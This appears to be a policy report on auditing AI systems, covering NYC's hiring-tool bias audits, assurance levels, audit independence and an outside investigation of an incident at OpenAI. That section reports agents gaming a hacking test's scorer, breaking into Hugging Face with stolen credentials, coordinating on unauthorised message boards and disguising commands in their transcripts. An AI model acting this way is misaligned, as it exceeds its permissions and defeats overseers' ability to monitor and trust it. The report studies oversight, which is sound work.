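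The main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which might have favoured Anthropic's models, so Rhodes and Singer had two judges from other companies regrade the stored answers. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but one model's overall score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges on a scale from 0 to 1. An outsider could use such results to say which of two models follows the rules better, but if a regulator set a pass mark of 0.7, whether a model passed could depend on the choice of judge.

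Rhodes and Singer used different prompts, scoring and models from SpecEval, so their results aren't a replication of it. SpecEval scores individual answers, whereas their 70.7% figure counts constraints, and a quarter of their prompts were deliberately adversarial. They also define a measure of whether a model still follows a rule when a request is reworded, which would be an ordinary consistency check, but they haven't measured it yet.

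### Test prompts and real use

Like the invented lender, a provider can object that the tests behind almost all these findings don't resemble real use. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, chose prompts to draw both compliant and non-compliant answers, so their scores don't measure how often customers see a breach. Anthropic's test gives every topic equal weight, although people ask about some far more than others, and it covers only a single request and response. Phan and colleagues point out that some bias may appear only in a longer conversation, after a user has revealed a political opinion.

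OpenAI also criticises political tests that cover only a small part of everyday use. It built its own test around realistic, open-ended questions to ChatGPT. The company can compare these questions with what its users actually ask, but outsiders can't, because they don't have the users' conversations.

Stray and colleagues came closer to real use by using 200 lightly edited questions from Reddit posts. They included both neutral and politically charged questions about the same issues. People approved less of the answers to the charged questions, which suggests that a test made up of neutral questions could overstate how much people approve of a model's answers. But the posts were addressed to other people, and people may ask chatbots different questions. The participants also saw only single answers.

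Artificial prompts can also distort a result by making the test obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models tied all four every time. The researchers then asked an open question about what the request was for, and the models' answers described a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so these results don't prove that they were hiding a preference. When the researchers made the comparison less obvious by mixing applicants of different quality, the answers identified a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no clear racial gap.

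Vohra and Ravikiran found that the form of the request made little difference. Many companies have a model record its decision by calling a software function instead of writing "yes" or "no", and when the researchers tested this method, they again found no significant gap. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, though real systems may use it. In a small rerun with reasoning turned on, the hiring gap in ratings was closer to zero.

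None of these studies changed the name or political side in a random sample of real customer requests. If a provider reran such a sample with these changes, and an outside auditor chose the requests, the test would measure the breach rate for real customers, which tests using Reddit posts or fictitious applicants cannot do.

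## The record of New York City's required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias, normally using records of real applicants, and to publish the results. Such records can show how a tool has treated the people who applied, which tests with fictitious applicants can't. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to demand bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

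The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to assess candidates for jobs or promotion. They must commission an independent audit of the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The companies that make the tools have no duties under the law. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

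The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer's use of a tool but not another's, and each employer decides whether its own use is covered.

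### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and then calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these rates and ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

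Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission describes this "four-fifths rule" as only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no passing score. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could keep using it without breaking this law, though doing so might break laws against discrimination.

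The ratio compares real applicants, who differ in their qualifications as well as their race and sex, whereas a test that swaps names on identical applications changes only the names. Neither a low ratio nor a ratio of 1 therefore shows whether the tool treated equally qualified people the same.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large gap if the employer selects fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

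Readers can recompute the ratios in a published summary because it must give the number of applicants and the selection or scoring rate for each group. DCWP's worked example contains a mistake that readers can find by comparing its tables. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. Another table, which divides applicants by sex, lists only 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, which would give a ratio of 0.84. The tables can't both be right, because the first has only 13 more applicants than the second but 32 more selections. But readers can't check a summary against the employer's records, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish them.

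### The search for audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues gave them 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers that the researchers had identified in a pilot study of published audits. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and recorded anything that might be relevant for the researchers to check. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which produced two more audits.

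The final count was 18 employers with audits (5%) and 13 with notices (3%). Only 11 had both. The 5% may be too high for employers in general, because the list included companies from the pilot study. The count of notices may be too low, because the students didn't submit applications and so couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

A missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also be withholding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law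 didn't apply to them.

There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

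An employer can save money by keeping its audit results secret. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in penalties. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of the audits. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. They copied the results into a single dataset, checked the entries against the originals, and compared tools, auditors and years.

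In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted here if any of them is low. All the low ratios concerned race, alone or combined with sex.

Small groups often produce low ratios by chance, so the figure of 53% doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants. In a group of 30, it will select fewer than 40% about one time in ten, which gives a ratio below 0.8 against a large group selected at 50%. With five such groups, the chance that at least one has a low ratio is about 41%. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but the groups left out are mostly Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

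Missing information about applicants creates much more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x further applicants might belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

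s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

In DCWP's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and there were 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the other groups' rates stayed the same, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Under the same deliberately extreme assumption, that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could actually be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants.

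Some audits contain no information about real applicants. The rule allows "test data" when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. DCWP has set no standard for such data. In one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which tends to give every group a similar result whatever the tool does. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

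Readers may learn little about an employer from the audit it posts, even if the audit uses data from real applicants. The rule lets employers pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, including companies hiring for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all covering tools from the vendor HireVue, that seemed to share results from the same analyses. Readers often can't tell how many of the applicants in a pooled audit applied to the employer that posted it.

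Auditors also applied the formula differently. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, because the auditor hadn't compared every group with the most selected one. This can hide a low ratio. If three groups have selection rates of 40%, 30% and 24%, the third group's ratio is 0.6 under the rule but 0.8 if the auditor compares it with the second group. Some tables also gave selection rates that didn't match their own counts of applicants and selections, and rounding could explain only some of these discrepancies.

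Comparisons over time were also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, overwriting the earlier one. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool was different or because different people had applied.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

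DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find violations. It asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

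The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These figures come from DLA Piper, a law firm, and from Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits. Both firms sell services to employers worried about enforcement. Neither account names the companies or describes the individual violations, and several of the 17 may concern the same company.

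The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. The check could therefore reveal faults in those audits, but not employers that had illegally failed to publish one.

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is only weak evidence of compliance, since the agency had barely looked and most complaints probably never reached it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and record complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without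 them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The agency has since had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that he has taken a more aggressive approach, with algorithmic decisions among his early priorities, and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. These changes make enforcement more likely, but they aren't evidence that DCWP has penalised anyone under Local Law 144. The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees (*A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

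### Problems that better measurement can't fix

If every audit used the employer's own applicants, complete data on race and sex, and the employer's actual cut-off, the ratios would be far more informative. But employers could still decide that the law didn't cover them or keep a bad result secret. Better measurement might even give employers more reason to hide bad results, because a reliable bad result is more useful to a plaintiff than a doubtful one.

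To reduce employers' discretion, Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. An outsider who learned that an employer was using a tool with no registered audit would then have clear evidence of a violation.

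A more accurate ratio also wouldn't make employers accountable for their results, because nobody has the job of judging it. DCWP can penalise an employer for having no audit, but it refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An employer can therefore satisfy DCWP with a terrible ratio that the Commission may never look at.

Courts may fill some of this gap. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that this conflicts with federal policy, since President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. An employer can still defend a tool with a low ratio by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business,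 and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

New York City requires bias audits but sets no limit on their results. Illinois civil rights law, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

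### What the law made public

Despite these faults, the law gave outsiders figures they had rarely been able to see. Wright and colleagues note that even federal regulators would usually have needed a discrimination complaint to obtain an employer's selection rates. By November 2024, audits of tools from 22 vendors were public, and Gerchick and colleagues have released their dataset and code so that others can extend the work. Researchers found the random scores and miscalculated ratios only because employers had published them. The Comptroller's staff used the researchers' lists to check DCWP's work.

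The law has also led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unknown whether applicants are better off, because the law doesn't require employers to publish the same figures for the human recruiters who replace the software.

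## Outside audits of frontier AI developers in law and in practice

New York's law gave outsiders some figures about hiring tools, but it put no duties on the companies that build those tools. Outsiders can see even less of the work at frontier AI developers, which build the most capable models available. They can query a released model, but they can't study a developer's internal models or test records without its permission. OpenAI gave three researchers access in the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing (models that use software tools and act over many steps without supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

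### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation, and joined under a contract with METR. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident and stress its limits: three researchers, six days, seven agreed questions, no access to the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact anything non-public. The investigators confirm each point in their report and explain how some of them came about.

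OpenAI first offered the investigators two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. It invited them back for two more days after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and for another two after they raised questions about what was missing. Six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. They covered which models took part, their instructions, what the agents did and in what order, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their conduct.

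The agreement excluded everything else, so the investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read do date from then or later. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and went on to compromise more of its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either.

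About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun them with one circumstance changed. For example, they couldn't tell new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether the agents still tried to falsify them. Such a comparison would have tested the agents' stated reasons, using the same method as changing the name on a loan application.

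### What the investigators established

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

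The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts that OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the secret codes that proved success, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. On OpenAI's added question, the investigators concluded that the test had contributed. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the permitted way, which gives an agent assigned one of them a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

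The investigators could check part of the evidence by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. This is a useful test for omissions, but both sets of records came from OpenAI. A company could have passed the test by removing the same agents from both, unless other agents' messages referred to the missing ones.

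The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had disguised commands as different ones. Every case the investigators noticed was an obvious small trial, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases, since successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

The three investigators couldn't read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. For example, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the agent analysing this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might even have overstated the problem, because other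 attackers had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had deliberately lied, but doubted their own ability to detect it.

### Who controlled the published report

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. Both sides agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

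The investigators kept one protection against misleading cuts, a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had made any undisclosed cuts that were important to their conclusions. They declared that it had not. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They acknowledge that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

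Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms. One complained that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Someone who replied agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. The return visits suggest that OpenAI wanted the agreed questions answered properly, but they don't help with the questions it excluded. Readers who doubt the answers can't repeat the work, because OpenAI holds the full transcripts and has shut down the model. OpenAI also published its own account of the incident, which the investigators neither saw beforehand nor checked.

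### Four levels of assurance

Seven months before the METR report, Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every audit should state how much confidence it supports. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs below are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What could still escape her | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
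| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Wholly new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

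Suppose an auditor tests a developer's model on 400 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the name, and finds no breach. At level 1, she can report this result for the configuration the company gave her, but she largely has to trust the company's description of it. At level 2, she would also compare the audited model statistically with the one customers use, and rerun some of the company's own tests to check whether it had published only favourable results. At level 3, monitoring should alert her to later changes, and at level 4, her conclusion should hold even if the company had tried hard to deceive her. Higher levels make it more certain that the answers are genuine, but they don't make a test of 400 pairs more likely to reveal rare breaches.

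Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered level 1 already achievable and expected level 2 to be practicable by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 still depend on methods that don't exist in usable form, such as a reliable account of everything a company's chips have computed. The OpenAI investigation examined one incident and was not an audit of this kind, but its length and its reliance on data the company selected put it closest to level 1.

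They also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of one product. A company runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with fewer restrictions. An auditor who checks only the best-known model can be right about it and still badly misjudge the company. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even an excellent audit of ChatGPT would have missed it.

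Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI models or insure against AI risks. These organisations would gain business if companies adopted the proposal. Its claims about what companies ought to buy therefore deserve more caution, though its reasoning about what each level can detect is no weaker.

### When a finding should expire

An audit report usually carries one date, although the things it describes change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Auditors would monitor the live service's behaviour automatically.

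Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lose its status until someone reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply for an amended certificate.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no agreement on this yet. A certificate for one of OpenAI's hosted models could lapse many times a day if every new configuration code counted. If only a new model name counted, a certificate for GPT-4o would have stayed in force after the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users.

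An auditor could check whether a finding about a consistency rule still holds by testing the system's behaviour on new pairs every week, and suspend the finding if the breach rate rose above a limit set in advance. Changes to the system that don't affect compliance with the rule would not trigger a suspension.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for grading how independent an audit is, whereas assurance levels describe how thorough it is. The protocol is designed for AI agents, both as auditors and as the systems under audit, and scores each audit from 0 to 3 in three respects.

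| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | Another team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| What technology the two share | Same model family, tools and hosting | A different version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared trained component; anyone can rerun the key checks without the audited company |
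| Who could have altered the evidence | The system under audit wrote it | The provider keeps the logs | Nobody, unnoticed, once an outside witness has registered the signed records | Nobody, even beforehand, because protected hardware or a proof shows how the records arose |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because a company can get a good report it doesn't deserve by exploiting just one weakness: an auditor it controls, an auditing tool that misses the same faults as the audited system, or records it can rewrite. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get 0 if she used the company's own model to analyse the system's account of itself.

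The score for shared technology rests on some simple mathematics. Suppose the audited system and the auditing system each miss a fault with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each misses one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.44 they both miss about 5%, and with perfect correlation 10%, so the second system adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping, because n auditors with correlation ρ are worth only

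n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of three models judging whether a reply obeys a company's rules would be worth about 1.6 independent judges. Those nine judges were rating text and not auditing a company, so the figure is only a rough guide.

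They then calculated what different audits would catch, using assumed values for these correlations and for the chance that an auditor reports what she finds. In this model, an internal team that uses an agent from the same model family and the provider's logs reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Changing two of the assumptions moves that figure between 2.0% and 15.7%. For the kind of fault each arrangement handles worst, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family catches 8.9%, while an internal team with different technology and well-protected records catches 51.6%. These numbers follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured them in real audits. They illustrate why hiring an outside firm may achieve little if it relies on the client's own model.

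The same calculations show a weakness in the grading. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it reports to the company. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets a 2, although in the model it catches only 45.8% of the hardest faults. The scales measure different things, so a 1 on one may weaken an audit less than a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three scores. A regulator that relied only on the lowest could prefer the worse audit.

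Under this protocol, the investigation at OpenAI would score 1 at best. METR was a separate organisation, but OpenAI kept the logs, agents had altered some of them, and an OpenAI model did most of the reading. The investigators' own checks of individual transcripts deserve a higher score, because a person shares no software with the system she is checking.

A consistency check on fixed answers can rely much less on technology shared with the provider, because anyone can compare "approve" with "refuse" without a language model or the provider's help. The answers still come from the provider's service, so an outsider who reruns the comparison can confirm that the auditor compared the answers correctly, but not that a breach occurred.

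Authentic records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that stopped reading web pages at 8,388,608 bytes, so it could sign a genuine record that covered only the first part of a longer page. They therefore require every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. In the lender's case, these details would show if an auditor had sampled only website applications or dropped the pairs in which the assistant declined to answer.

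### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But the article doesn't say that two applications differing only in the applicant's name must get the same recommendation. Somebody would still have to turn the general duty into a rule precise enough to test.

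Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit and hiring. They do this by reviewing their quality management and technical documentation. No outside auditor has to test how the system behaves, and the provider shows the documentation to the authorities only if they ask. The authorities can fine a provider whose system breaks the rules and order it to correct or withdraw the system.

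Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It reviews the documentation and can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Ghanem and Al-Bander score self-assessment as 1 for control of the auditor and a notified body as 3. The 3 looks generous, since the Act lets the provider choose its notified body and providers normally pay the fees. Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that the article doesn't address shared technology or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Article 12, for example, requires automatic logs but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident.

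An amending law adopted in June 2026 postponed these duties on providers until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, any outside check on a credit or hiring system under the Act is voluntary.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger this duty. The law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents carried out the attack during one. Even if a developer reported an incident, the state would receive the developer's own account rather than the findings of an outside investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents themselves and to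 let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

Breaches of consistency rules are even further from what these laws were written to address. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 and New York State's similar RAISE Act only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, the category that an unequal answer would most naturally fit.

Requirements for independent testing can be vague. A toolkit that the British government published in September 2026 for AI in the public sector recommends tests by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander object that a department could follow this recommendation and lower its official risk score even if the testers used the same model family as the system and the system's operators could rewrite the logs. New York City's rules for bias audits likewise define independence only by the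 auditor's relationship with the company.

### Paying the auditor and letting her in

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and letting companies choose their own auditors has caused problems in other industries. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They wanted progress towards new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

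Their other safeguards come mostly from financial auditing. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on the other side. An audit firm should avoid depending heavily on one client. Rules elsewhere often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but so few companies develop frontier AI that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below it. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, under standards that the government would have to approve. It is modelled on the body that the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

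The investigation at OpenAI shows that an investigator who takes no fee can still depend on the developer. The free model use alone was worth about $400,000, enough by Brundage and colleagues' estimate to pay for an entire level 1 audit. An investigator who refused it would have needed other funding or would have read far fewer transcripts, and she would still have needed OpenAI's permission to enter.

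Brundage and colleagues propose settling the terms of access and publication in standard contracts before an audit begins. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would record the company's objections and her own replies where appropriate, so that readers could see what had changed. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The public might see only a summary, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. METR's terms had some of these features, but the public report doesn't record which passages changed in response to OpenAI's comments.

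Some developers now favour embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for long periods. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators could see internal models and catch problems before release, but they would work on the company's premises and under its rules. One safeguard under discussion, having employees watch the evaluators, would also give the company a good idea of what they were looking for.

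An outside auditor and an embedded evaluator could divide the work of checking a consistency rule. The auditor could write the pairs, send them through the channel that customers use, and publish the results without asking the company's permission. The evaluator could then confirm which configuration had answered and whether the company had treated the auditor's queries differently, and could report when a later change meant the test should be repeated. The auditor would need no internal access, and the evaluator would have to report only a few facts that reveal little about how the model works.
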